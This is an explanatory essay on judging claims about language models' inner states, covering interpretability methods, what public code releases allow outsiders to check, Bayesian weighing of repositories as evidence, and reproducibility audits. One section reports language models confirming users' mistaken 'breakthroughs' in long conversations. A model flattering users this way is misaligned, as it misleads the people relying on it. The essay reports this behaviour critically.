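# Public code as evidence for claims about neural network cognition, and what replicating such claims requires

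## What a research repository contains and what a claim about a network's inner states says

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network between input and output. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants. Some of it uses psychological terms, reporting that a model holds a thought, introspects, or has a workspace. Such reports increasingly come with a repository, a public store of the project's code, which may include a package that anyone can install and run.

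In a typical case from the summer of 2026, researchers published a claim about language models together with public code. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that these models keep a small, privileged set of internal representations which they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the long technical paper on 6 July in a plain-language post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). A reader might install the companion code, *jacobian-lens*, run it on some other model and get sensible words. Whether this confirms that language models have a workspace depends on what the release contains and on how much people claim when they use the word "workspace". Judging either requires some knowledge of how these networks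 work.

### Layers, activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It computes this prediction through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the results of the layers before it. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token position while it processes a particular text. Most current language models are transformers, which have one long vector of these numbers, called the residual stream, at each position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it. Gurnee and colleagues describe the stream as encoding little more than the identity of the current token at the start. At the end, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the one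 the model predicts as most likely to come next.

One test sentence reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model's top continuation is "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a person would think of it before answering. To find out whether the network does this too, researchers have to examine its activations.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a single number in the vector is unlikely to stand for spiders alone. Neurons likely do this because a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in the vector. If a direction v represents a concept, an activation h contains more of that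 concept the larger its inner product with v.

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda (2026), who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues from first principles that we should expect such directions. A problem with several serial steps has intermediate results, such as the 7 in (3 + 4) × 2. Whatever passes between layers has to pass through the residual stream, so the 7 should be somewhere in it. The argument also assumes that the 7 is represented as a direction, which the field calls the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda adds that if many parts of a network produce or use the same concept, one consistent direction per layer is efficient, much like a shared interface in good software. He grants that other arrangements are conceivable, and that a concept produced by only one part and used by only one part may never use the shared direction.

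### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe is a detector for one concept chosen in advance. To build one for "spider", a researcher can average the activations over prompts that imply a spider in different ways, then subtract the average over prompts that imply many different things. The result is a candidate direction for the concept. Probes take little compute, but Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. A probe can succeed by detecting information in the activations that the model never uses.

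A lens needs no such choice beforehand, because it turns an activation into words. The oldest version, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens. The Jacobian lens of the 2026 paper first corrects for the layers in between. On the spider prompt, "spider" appears in the list at intermediate layers. But a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and a concept without a single-token name may not appear at all.

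Probes and lenses only let researchers observe activations. To find out whether an activation affects the network's output, they change it partway through the computation and let the remaining layers run. Three such interventions are common.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv. This tests whether more of the concept is enough to change the output.

Ablation subtracts from h its component along the direction v, leaving h − (⟨v,h⟩/⟨v,v⟩)v, to see what the model can no longer do. The lack of an effect is hard to interpret because, as Nanda points out, an imperfect direction removes only a fraction of the concept, and a stronger intervention also introduces more of the direction's error.

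Swapping exchanges one concept for another. Suppose an activation h contains 5 units along "spider" and 1 along "ant". The swap changes these amounts to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the two directions, let c be the pair of amounts that best describes h in terms of them, and let σ exchange the two entries of c. The new activation is then h + V(σ(c) − c). When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

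### What a release may hold

"The code is public" can mean quite different things. A release may contain any of the following, and few contain all of them.

| Part of a release | What it is | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Method code | Functions that carry out the technique on any suitable model | Whether the program matches the description; whether a separate implementation agrees with it |
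| Experiment scripts | Programs for one study's experiments, with its settings, exclusions and scoring rules | How the researchers got from measurements to each printed number |
| Prompts | The exact input texts | Whether the wording gives the answer away; how narrow the choice of cases is |
| Raw outputs | Responses and measurements before anyone scored them | Counts, grading and missing trials, without access to the model |
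| Fitted parameters | Numbers that the technique estimates from a model before use, such as a probe's direction | Whether one's own fit comes out the same |
| Model weights | The parameters of the network under study | Whether the effect occurs in that very network, including in experiments nobody has tried on it |

Method code and experiment scripts are easy to confuse because both are Python files. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), is method code, a general tool that traces which internal features contributed to a model's next token, draws the result as a graph, and lets the user intervene on the features to test the interpretation. It runs on models of up to 14 billion parameters and needs only a single prompt. The algorithm comes from an earlier paper, whose first author, Emmanuel Ameisen, also worked on the library. No public implementation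 of the algorithm existed when Hanna and colleagues began. Someone who runs the library on a new sentence learns how that model handles that sentence, but checking the earlier paper's figures would require the prompts, settings and scoring rules behind them. Experiment scripts may reproduce a figure exactly but be useless for anything else.

The companion code for the workspace paper is closer to the tool end. Anthropic describes *jacobian-lens* as a reference implementation that is not maintained and does not accept contributions. The code fits the lens to open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), applies it, and displays the readings interactively. The package includes synthetic prompt sets for replication and for evaluating lenses, but not model weights or text corpora. Gurnee and colleagues report their results by default on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights Anthropic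 has not released, so outsiders cannot rerun the spider example on that model. They can try the same swap on an open model such as Qwen. A success there would support a claim about Qwen and make the claim about Claude more plausible, but it would not test the claim about Claude.

Method code does let readers test statements about the method. According to the README, about 100 prompts suffice for a usable lens, where the paper used 1,000. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis, supports this with fits on a public text collection. The error shrank with the square root of the number of prompts, and 100 were enough to bring it below the noise between two fits on separate halves of the data. Programmers can also check their own code against public code. *J-Lens* describes a port of the lens to a machine without a graphics card, for which the programmer used the official repository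 only as a reference to check against.

Fitted parameters can reveal errors that nothing else does. The Hugging Face page *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for specific models, fitted with Anthropic's library. The notes to another collection, *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, describe four wrong attempts that all returned plausible numbers. Only a comparison with a published lens exposed the mistakes. One of the conventions at issue was whether "layer 20" means the vector that enters the twentieth block or the one that leaves it.

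Raw outputs matter most where scoring involves judgement. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much "experiential language" a model used when it described its own stream of consciousness. The score was the average of three yes-or-no verdicts from another language model. An outsider would need the responses themselves to grade them again and check the averages.

### Five claims of rising strength

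A complete release would still leave open which claim the experiments support. Of the spider prompt one might assert any of these:

1. The model behaves as though it had worked out "spider": it answers "8".
2. The information can be decoded: a probe or a lens finds "spider" in the activations.
3. The model uses the information: a change to it changes the answer to match.
4. The information plays the role that some cognitive term names, so that "spider" is in a workspace, or is a thought on which the model can introspect.
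5. There is experience: it is like something to be the model while it has "spider" in mind.

Each asserts more than the one before, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

A model could correctly answer "8" from a stored association between web-spinning, legs and the number, without representing a spider as an intermediate step, so behaviour cannot establish that a given intermediate step exists. A blank lens reading also does not establish that the information is absent. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue texts with a fixed line width, which requires some record of how many characters are already on the line. The model broke its lines at about the right column, though almost no number words appeared in the lens. They did appear when the model was asked how long the line was.

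Another of their experiments shows that a representation can be decoded from a model's activations even when the model isn't using it for the task at hand. The model read a passage in Spanish and then did one of four tasks. "Spanish" was legible in the activations at comparable rates in all four, so the lens readings alone could not distinguish the tasks. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model now answered "French" when asked for the language of the passage, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The sample was only eight passages, but the difference between tasks was sharp.

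A successful swap is much better evidence of use, but it can have other explanations. The "spider" direction may already contain a little of the "8" direction, so that the swap also adds some "6". Nanda considers a similar worry for prompts about countries and capitals, where a general "Frenchness" in the activations might combine with "is a capital" to yield Paris, with no step through France. If either explanation is right, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the intermediate, and at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which counts against both explanations. On some of the prompts that Nanda examined in an open Qwen model, however, the two swaps were comparably effective. A claim that a network uses an intermediate is also a claim about how often it does so. Over 50 two-step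 prompts, swapping the intermediate brought the matching answer to the top in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

To say that a representation the network uses also plays a cognitive role, one needs a definition of that role, which comes from outside the network. "Workspace" comes from global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which many specialised processors work in parallel and share selected information through a common channel of limited capacity. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the paper and published their responses as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one response, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three things the claim could mean. The weakest is that some representations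 are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger version is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters and what follows. The strongest adds the rest of the theory, including specialised modules and the broadcast of the same content to all of them. They find strong support for the weakest version and suggestive evidence for the stream. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not have evidence of clearly encapsulated modules. The spider swap is equally good evidence under all three readings, so it cannot distinguish between them.

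The paper takes no position on subjective experience. Butlin and his co-authors use the philosopher Ned Block's 1995 distinction to explain why having a workspace would leave that question open. Information is access conscious when it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, which is a fact about how a system processes information. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, and it might require something more, such as a living body. They remain highly uncertain whether language models have it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, disagree that anything more is needed. In their view, being conscious of information consists in its entering the workspace, and they expect the supposedly separate problem of experience to disappear as the functional account becomes more complete. The step from the fourth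 claim to the fifth is therefore much smaller for them, though they also see large differences between Claude and a human mind, including Claude's lack of a body and of lasting episodic memory. Both groups were commenting on the same experiments, and running the code again would not resolve their disagreement because it is about what consciousness is.

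## Whether the existence of a public package is evidence

Readers may be more inclined to believe a claim about a network's inner states if it comes with an installable package. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, so whether this inclination is reasonable depends on whether true claims come with working code more often than false ones do.

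### The likelihood ratio

Let H be the claim and E the observation. P(E|H) is the probability of observing E if H is true, and P(E|not H) is the probability of observing it if H is false. E supports H to the degree that P(E|H) exceeds P(E|not H). Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which fixes how far a reader should move:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

Odds here are the probability of H divided by the probability of not H, so a 20 percent probability is odds of 0.25. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* gives the same rule for any two rival hypotheses and calls the likelihood ratio the Bayes factor.

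According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Evidence E multiplies the odds of a hypothesis H by P(E|H)/P(E|not H). Since P(E|H) cannot exceed 1, this ratio cannot exceed 1/P(E|not H). If 60 percent of false claims come with a repository, finding a repository can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 1.67, even if every true claim comes with one.

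The denominator, P(E|not H), is also harder to estimate, because it is an average over all the ways the claim could be false, weighted by how plausible each is. A claim that a model has a workspace could be false because of a programming error, because the authors happened to choose prompts that work, or because a probe picked up information that the model never uses. Someone who considers only the possibility that the results are random noise will get a much smaller number and overrate the evidence.

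### Three hypotheses about one repository

A release bears on at least three hypotheses, which are easy to run together:

- The code hypothesis: the program computes what its description says.
- The numbers hypothesis: the figures printed in the paper came from this program.
- The state hypothesis: the network has the internal state that the authors claim.

Public code may have produced a paper's numbers, the code may be correct, and the network may have the claimed state. Any of these can be true while the others are false. A program that reads the wrong layer may have produced every number in the paper. Correct code may have produced accurate numbers from a network that lacks the claimed state, and a network may have the state even if the code is broken.

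The same observation can therefore be strong evidence for one hypothesis and weak evidence for another. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure of the numbers hypothesis, runs the code, and gets the printed figures. (All the inputs in this example and the next are invented.) If the figures came from this program, the run should reproduce them about 95 percent of the time, with occasional failures because a library has changed. If they came from somewhere else, a match would be a coincidence, with a probability of perhaps 5 percent. A match is 19 times as likely if the figures came from this program, so the reader is now more than 99 percent sure.

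The same run is much weaker evidence for the state hypothesis. If most false claims of this kind come from real results that researchers misinterpreted, then the code behind a false claim will usually reproduce the reported figures too. Suppose it does so 75 percent of the time. The ratio is then 0.95/0.75, or 1.27.

The table follows a reader who starts out giving the state hypothesis 20 percent.

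| Observation | Probability if the network has the state | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the state hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repository exists | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% |
| Its code reproduces the printed figures | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.27 | about 30% |
| A controlled independent replication succeeds | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | about 77% |

The repository and the successful run together raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 20 percent to 30. The replication raises it most of the way from there to 100 percent, because a false claim would seldom have passed.

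Multiplying the ratios assumes that each pair of probabilities already takes the earlier observations into account. The 10 percent chance that a false claim passes the replication must hold even given that the original code ran and gave the printed figures. That is plausible if the new team's mistakes are unrelated to the old team's, but not if the new team installed the same package, with the same error in it, and ran it on the same prompts. If a false claim would pass such a replication 70 percent of the time and everything else stays the same, the ratio in the last row drops from 8 to 1.14, and the reader's final probability that the claim is true drops from 77 percent to 33 percent.

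### Release as a signal

Why think that true claims come with repositories more often than false ones? The best argument treats release as a signal of what the authors know about their own work:

1. Public code exposes its authors to refutation, because anyone can run it and look for errors.
2. Authors whose results are weak avoid this exposure more often than authors whose results are strong.
3. So release indicates that the authors are confident, and confident authors are right more often than doubtful ones.

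Releasing a package exposes only the released parts of the work to refutation. Anthropic's release for the workspace paper is mostly method code, so it exposes the lens to refutation much more than it does the claims about Claude.

The best-known evidence on whether authors with weak results avoid exposure is about data sharing in psychology. In the summer of 2005, researchers requested the raw data behind 141 recent papers, whose authors had all signed a statement promising to share it. Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, followed up on 49 of the papers, from two journals. Twenty-one authors had shared some data. Of the other 28, thirteen never answered, three said that the data were lost or that they had no time, and twelve promised to send the data later but still had not six years on.

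The 49 papers contained 1,148 results reported as statistically significant, meaning that the p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect) was below 0.05. Wicherts and colleagues recalculated each p-value from the test statistic printed beside it. Forty-nine printed values were wrong, and 47 of them were too small, which made the results look stronger than they were. The papers without shared data contained about half of all the results but 36 of the 49 errors. Their recalculated p-values also tended to be closer to 0.05.

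In seven papers the error was serious, because a result presented as significant turned out not to be. The data had not been shared for any of these seven, but had been for 21 of the 42 papers without such an error. Not sharing was therefore twice as common for papers with a serious error, and on these counts it doubles the odds of one, from 1 to 6 up to 1 to 3. With only seven such papers, it would be rash to conclude that authors who share never make serious errors.

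Wicherts and colleagues point out that their results are only correlational. Authors may have withheld data for fear of what a reanalysis would show, or careful researchers may both keep better archives and make fewer mistakes. Sharing is a good sign under either explanation, but if the second is right, it will stop being one when journal rules or coding tools make everyone's archives tidy.

The evidence from machine learning is weaker. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at their authors' code. He counted an attempt as a success if his own program confirmed at least 75 percent of the paper's claims, with some allowance for small differences, and he succeeded with 162. Authors had released code for 92 of those 162 papers (57 percent)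 and for 44 of the 93 failures (47 percent), a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The success rate was 64 percent overall, 68 percent for papers with released code, and 59 percent for papers without it. The relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.213), so the data are consistent with a weak signal or none. Raff saw reasons why the relationship could go either way. Authors who release code may care more about reproduction, or they may leave details out of the paper because readers can find them in the code.

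Other signs predicted success better. Raff reproduced all 45 of the papers that he had to read only once before he had a working program. He also emailed authors with questions about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. By the same arithmetic, a reply has a likelihood ratio of about 6.5, but it may also contribute to success by supplying a missing detail, so it is not just a sign of quality.

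As Raff acknowledges, these results depend on one implementer with his own background and interests. A success meant that an algorithm performed as described, which does not by itself show that a network has an internal state. Both studies also draw on papers from before coding agents existed. The psychology papers date from 2004, and Raff's sample ends in 2017.

Since then, institutions have begun to reward release for its own sake. *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses* reports that over 100 journals used badges for open data and materials as of January 2026. Badges give authors with weak results a reason to release too. This may be good for science, since there is more to check, but it makes release less informative.

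### Cheap code, popularity and silence

Publishing a package separates strong results from weak ones only if it is a greater burden for teams with weak results. Preparing a documented, installable package could once take weeks of skilled work, and a team that doubted its findings might not have bothered. Coding agents, language-model programs that write and debug software with little supervision, reduce that work for everybody. If the share of false claims that come with a repository rises from 60 to 78 percent, while the share for true claims stays at 80 percent, the ratio of the second share to the first falls from 1.33 to 1.03. A reader who gave a claim a 20 percent chance of being true before seeing its repository would still give it about 20 percent afterward.

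But agents also make checking faster, and an outsider who would never have spent a week on somebody else's repository might now spend an afternoon on it. If such checks became routine, releasing weak work would be riskier, which would strengthen the premise about exposure. Even then, a reader would learn much more from a package having survived the checks than from its being public.

A package's popularity measures how much it is used, not how much testing it has survived. GitHub, the most widely used host for public code, counts the stars that users give to projects they like or want to find again. Package indexes count downloads, including those by automated systems that reinstall everything each time they run. People may use a lens because it makes helpful pictures or because a famous laboratory published it, and these reasons hold whether or not language models have a workspace. The likelihood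 ratio of ten thousand stars is therefore close to 1 for the state hypothesis. It is somewhat higher for the code hypothesis, since any user might notice a bug.

The absence of reported flaws in a public package makes it more likely that the package is sound, but how much more likely depends on whether anyone has looked. Let q be the probability that someone would have found and reported a serious flaw by now if there were one. Ignoring false alarms, a sound package will certainly have no reports, while a flawed one will have none with probability 1 − q. The absence of reports therefore multiplies the odds that the package is sound by 1/(1 − q). If q is 5 percent, this factor is about 1.05, which barely changes the odds. If q is 90 percent, it is 10.

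Star counts do not reveal q. Thousands of people can install a package, run the example and be satisfied without comparing the code with the paper line by line. Thorough checks can be very slow. Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off. A single public report by someone who reimplemented the method and compared the outputs is better evidence about the code than any number of stars.

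### Breakthroughs made with a chatbot

The signalling argument also assumes that confident claimants are more likely to be right, which does not hold for one group. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a growing number of people who mistakenly believe they have made an important discovery with a language model. Typically, the person has published no peer-reviewed work in the area, and the model has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a long conversation or with its memory of earlier ones switched on. The model may also have written code or put the ideas into mathematical form. The discovery can be in any field, but eggsyntax lists AI and consciousness among the most likely, and a claim about a network's inner states can fall under both.

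These people are sincere and don't suspect that their results are weak, so they have no reason to avoid exposure, and many are frustrated that nobody will examine their work. If the model has already written the code, publishing it takes them almost no effort. The fact that the code runs also adds little evidence. Running a program tests the claim that it compresses files better than any other. But if the claim is that a network is aware of its own processing, running a program that prints an "awareness score" shows only that it computes a number to which its author gave that name.

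The main change for such a claim should be a lower prior. eggsyntax writes that many more people have been fooled than have made actual breakthroughs. A reader who starts at 1 percent instead of 20 and then sees everything in the table above (a repository, a successful run and a controlled independent replication) ends at about 12 percent. The replication is still by far the strongest evidence of the three, but it is also the hardest for such a claimant to get, because scientists face a flood of similar claims.

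eggsyntax recommends some cheaper steps to take first. One is to give the work to a different model, with memory off and without revealing whose work it is, having decided beforehand how much weight to put on the answer. The next is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, to preregister what it predicts (that is, to deposit the prediction publicly before gathering data), and then to run an experiment that could prove it wrong. In the comments Charlie Steiner objected that much good science follows no such sequence, since people also explain existing results, build instruments, or leave the experiment to others. He granted that the steps are a great way to convince people without much work on their part. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that readers who had been fooled would seize on any exception. For an outsider deciding what to read, Steiner's concession seems to me the important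 part of the exchange: a preregistered prediction that came true is difficult to produce for a false claim, and a repository is not.

Even so, a model's involvement is not a reason to dismiss a result. eggsyntax makes this point in an addendum responding to readers who had mocked the idea, and notes that language models are already used in a great deal of science.

### When the code is missing

When most authors release their code, a missing repository is stronger evidence against a claim than a repository is for it. In the worked example, 20 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones come without a repository, so a missing repository has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the probability that the claim is true from 20 percent to 11. A repository raises it only from 20 percent to 25.

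Where hardly anyone releases code, its presence can be stronger evidence about a claim than its absence. *Perspectives on scientific error* cites a survey in which 1 of 188 articles shared its analysis script. At that rate, a missing script has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, because true and false claims alike nearly always come without one. How much missing code should count against a claim therefore depends on how common sharing code was in that field at the time. In Raff's sample of machine-learning papers, a little over half had public code.

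How much a missing package counts against a claim also depends on whether there is another explanation for its absence. A company may withhold a model's weights for commercial reasons, whether or not its claims about the model are true. Raff mentions that OpenAI withheld information and data about GPT-2 over security concerns while people were trying to reproduce the results. But secrecy about weights is no reason to withhold an experiment's prompts or the rules for scoring its answers, so doubt is fairer if those are missing too. It is worse still to ignore a direct request, which is the behaviour Wicherts and colleagues studied.

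### Testable and severely tested

Public code makes a claim easier to test. Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, but the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, who draws on Popper, thinks that falsifiability as people usually understand it is the wrong standard. In *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), she calls it "both too strong and too weak". It is too weak because any crazy theory that someone has shown to be false would count as scientific, and too strong because hardly any interesting theory logically forbids a particular observation. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, John Norton makes the related complaint that dubious proposals usually do meet overwhelming contrary evidence, and their defenders then mask the failure with evasions. Public code does not prevent this. If an intervention on a supposed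 workspace has no effect, its defenders can always reply, sometimes correctly, that the lens was badly fitted or the model too small.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, asks instead whether a claim has passed a severe test. The claim must agree with the data, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. If a package has just been released and nobody has run it, the claim it accompanies is testable but untested. If someone then runs the package on a new model and gets sensible words, the claim agrees with some data, but the test was not severe, because a lens could return sensible words from a model that has no workspace. The test would not become severe even if the authors had sincerely tried to find flaws, because Mayo's conditions concern what the test was capable of finding.

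So far this fits the likelihood ratio, with Mayo's second condition corresponding to a small P(E|not H). But Mayo criticises using the ratio as a test, for two reasons. One is that the ratio compares only the hypotheses someone has thought to include. She takes an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend the Bayesian approach. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90 percent of swans are white" over that rival by an infinite factor. But it does not rule out 30 percent or 60 percent. Similarly, sensible words from a lens may favour "the model has a workspace" enormously over "the activations are noise" without ruling out any serious alternative.

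Her other reason is that the ratio ignores how the researchers arrived at their data. Suppose a team tries twenty sets of prompts, each with a 5 percent chance of giving a false success, and publishes only the set that worked. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 64 percent, so a reader who puts 0.05 in the denominator greatly overstates the evidence. A Bayesian can answer that the reader's evidence is that the team found a success to publish, so the denominator should be 0.64, and that if the team had published all twenty sets, the nineteen failures would count as data. I think this is a good answer to the problem of hidden results, but it leaves a disagreement about optional stopping, where researchers keep collecting trials until the result looks good. Van Dongen and his co-authors accept that the Bayes factor is the same whether or not the researchers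 fixed the number of trials in advance, while Mayo holds that a procedure with more chances to succeed by luck gives weaker evidence.

On either view, a reader needs to know what the researchers tried and left out, which a typical repository doesn't record. In *Popper, Falsification and Pseudoscience (Notes from my philstat seminar)* (2023), Mayo proposes judging the inquiry rather than the theory. A scientific inquiry must be able to block conclusions that no test has put at risk, trace a failed prediction to its actual cause, detect when selective reporting has made success too easy, and reject claims. Method code helps with tracing failures because an outsider can check whether a null result comes from a bug, but detecting selective reporting requires the discarded runs. Mayo also quotes a rule from the committee that investigated the fraudulent social psychologist Diederik Stapel: facts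 against a hypothesis must have at least as good a chance of emerging as facts in its favour. A demonstration notebook with ten prompts chosen because they worked breaks this rule, even if all its code is correct and public.

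## Running the authors' code again

Reproduction here means running the authors' code on their data to check whether it produces the reported numbers. This follows the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which calls a result reproducible if a second run of the same code and analysis on the same data, under the same conditions, gives a consistent answer. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across several studies of the same question, each with its own data.

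Older computer-science papers often use "reproduce" and "replicate" the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of the field's journals and conference proceedings, did so until it swapped the definitions to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Under ACM's current definitions, an independent group reproduces a result if it obtains it with the author's artifacts, ACM's word for a study's code, data and other digital objects, and replicates the result if it obtains it with artifacts it developed entirely itself. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 follow the old definitions, so "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 means what "Results Reproduced" means on a paper from 2021.

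The National Academies require new data for a replication, while ACM requires new artifacts. If someone rewrites a lens from its published description and gets the same result on the original prompts, that is a reimplementation in the terms used here, and it counts as a replication under ACM's definition but not the National Academies'.

### From download to comparison

Suppose researchers swapped one concept for another in an open-weight model and reported that its answer changed to match the new concept on 35 of 50 prompts. An outsider trying to reproduce this result has to get several things right before they have a number to compare with the original.

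The code has to be the version that produced the figure. Repositories change after publication, and a link leads to the latest version unless the authors also give a commit hash, which identifies one exact snapshot. Sometimes the right version was never public. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, quote a user who found that a package did not work as downloaded and guessed that its authors had changed their own copy without uploading the changes.

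The code also depends on an operating system, a version of the programming language, and libraries that other people keep changing. Careful authors pin their versions, meaning they list the exact release of every library. Without such a list, the outsider has to guess which releases were used. Muttakin and colleagues assumed that authors had worked with software from about two years before publication. One package from 2015 needed Ubuntu 12.04, an operating system that nobody could find on a working machine in 2025, so the team recreated it with Docker, a tool that runs software in an isolated environment.

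Rerunning the code also requires the data, which for a study of a language model include the prompts and the model's weights. The weights have to come from the same release the study used, because a developer can publish a corrected model under the old name.

If the experiment makes random choices, such as which prompts to use for fitting a probe, the outsider needs the seed, the number from which the program generates its random sequence. Results can still vary with the same seed, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between machines or even between runs. The difference is usually harmless, but if two tokens have almost the same score, it can change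 which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that choice.

An outsider can rerun the code for a language model study in two ways, which test different things. The first is to repeat only the analysis, starting from saved model outputs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a single command that regenerates its figures and table from saved records and checks that each file is byte-for-byte identical to the original, without calling a model. The second is to have the model produce its outputs again. For the same paper, this would mean querying models over the internet whose outputs are not deterministic, so there is no reason to expect identical files. A match from saved outputs confirms the arithmetic, but it does not show that the model would give similar outputs again.

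The last step is to compare the results, and the outsider should decide beforehand how large a difference to accept. The National Academies expect near bitwise agreement in many cases. With a tolerance of 5 percent, a rerun of the invented study could lose one of the 35 successful prompts but not two. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) accepted coefficients within 15 percent of the published ones, since its AI analysts mostly had to translate the original code into another programming language. The deviations turned out to be no larger than the rounding in the published tables. Anyone who read only that the results had passed a 15 percent test would have underestimated the agreement, so a reproduction report should give the size of the deviation as well as the verdict.

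A crash at any of these steps is obvious, but a run with the wrong setup can finish normally and print a number that looks fine. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 7,553 problems that users had reported on GitHub while trying to reproduce 1,149 machine-learning papers. "Silent wrong setup" was the largest category in every group of papers, at 52 to 59 percent of reports. Li and colleagues selected papers because users had reported problems with them, so their data show what kinds of problems users meet but not how often.

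They also tested whether coding agents could find the problems by reading the paper and the code without running anything. For about 90 percent of the papers from one 2026 conference, at least one of the ten problems the best agent considered most likely was related to a user's report. But the agent exactly identified only a quarter of the individual problems.

### How often published code runs

In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) used a fully automatic program to audit published code. A Jupyter notebook is a file that holds code, explanations and the code's output together, so an auditor can rerun the code and compare the new output with the old. Samuel and Mietchen searched a biomedical archive for papers that mentioned notebooks on GitHub and found 27,271 notebooks from 3,467 publications. Of these notebooks,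 15,817 were in Python and declared the libraries they needed in a standard file. The program could still install all the declared libraries for 10,388 of them. When it reran those, 1,203 finished without an error, and 879 of these gave the same results as the original.

Of the notebooks that the program reran, 8.5 percent gave identical results. Among those that finished running, the figure was 73 percent. Most of the failures were notebooks that no longer ran, mainly because their dependencies were poorly documented. A person might have repaired some of them in minutes.

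Muttakin and colleagues tried to run 100 packages, repairing them by hand where necessary. The packages came from papers published between 2015 and 2024 at ICSE, a leading software-engineering conference. The first author, a developer with over 12 years of experience, spent about 500 hours on them. A second developer spent another 150 hours on the packages the first couldn't run, and got only one more to run partially. Overall, 40 packages ran fully, 13 of them without modification, and 14 of the 40 reproduced the original results. The sample contained only packages that were still online and included something to run, so the rate for all ICSE papers would be lower.

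A ready-made environment may help. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) tested this with methods from computational social science and found a success rate of 72 percent with uncurated repositories and 90 percent in an online environment with everything already installed. The difference was not statistically significant, but the number of errors people encountered fell from 65 to 8. One method still failed online because it needed more memory than the service offered.

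These rates affect how much a failed reproduction should count against a paper. The worked example in the previous section assumed that a rerun would reproduce a paper's figures 95 percent of the time if they came from the released program, and 5 percent of the time by coincidence if they did not. If figures from the released program instead reappear only 35 percent of the time, as they did for the ICSE packages that ran, a match is still seven times as likely when the figures came from the program as when they did not. But a mismatch lowers a reader's confidence that they came from the program only from 90 percent to 86, compared with 32 under the original assumption. To learn more from a mismatch, someone has to find its cause.

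### Interpretability repositories

General audits may not work for research on the insides of neural networks, where the code must access a model's layers and often depends on how one library names and arranges them. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system that runs the code from such research and judges the work. They tested it on 30 projects. Ten were repositories that human researchers had published with their papers. An AI agent had produced the other twenty, ten by trying to replicate known results and ten by working on open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm.

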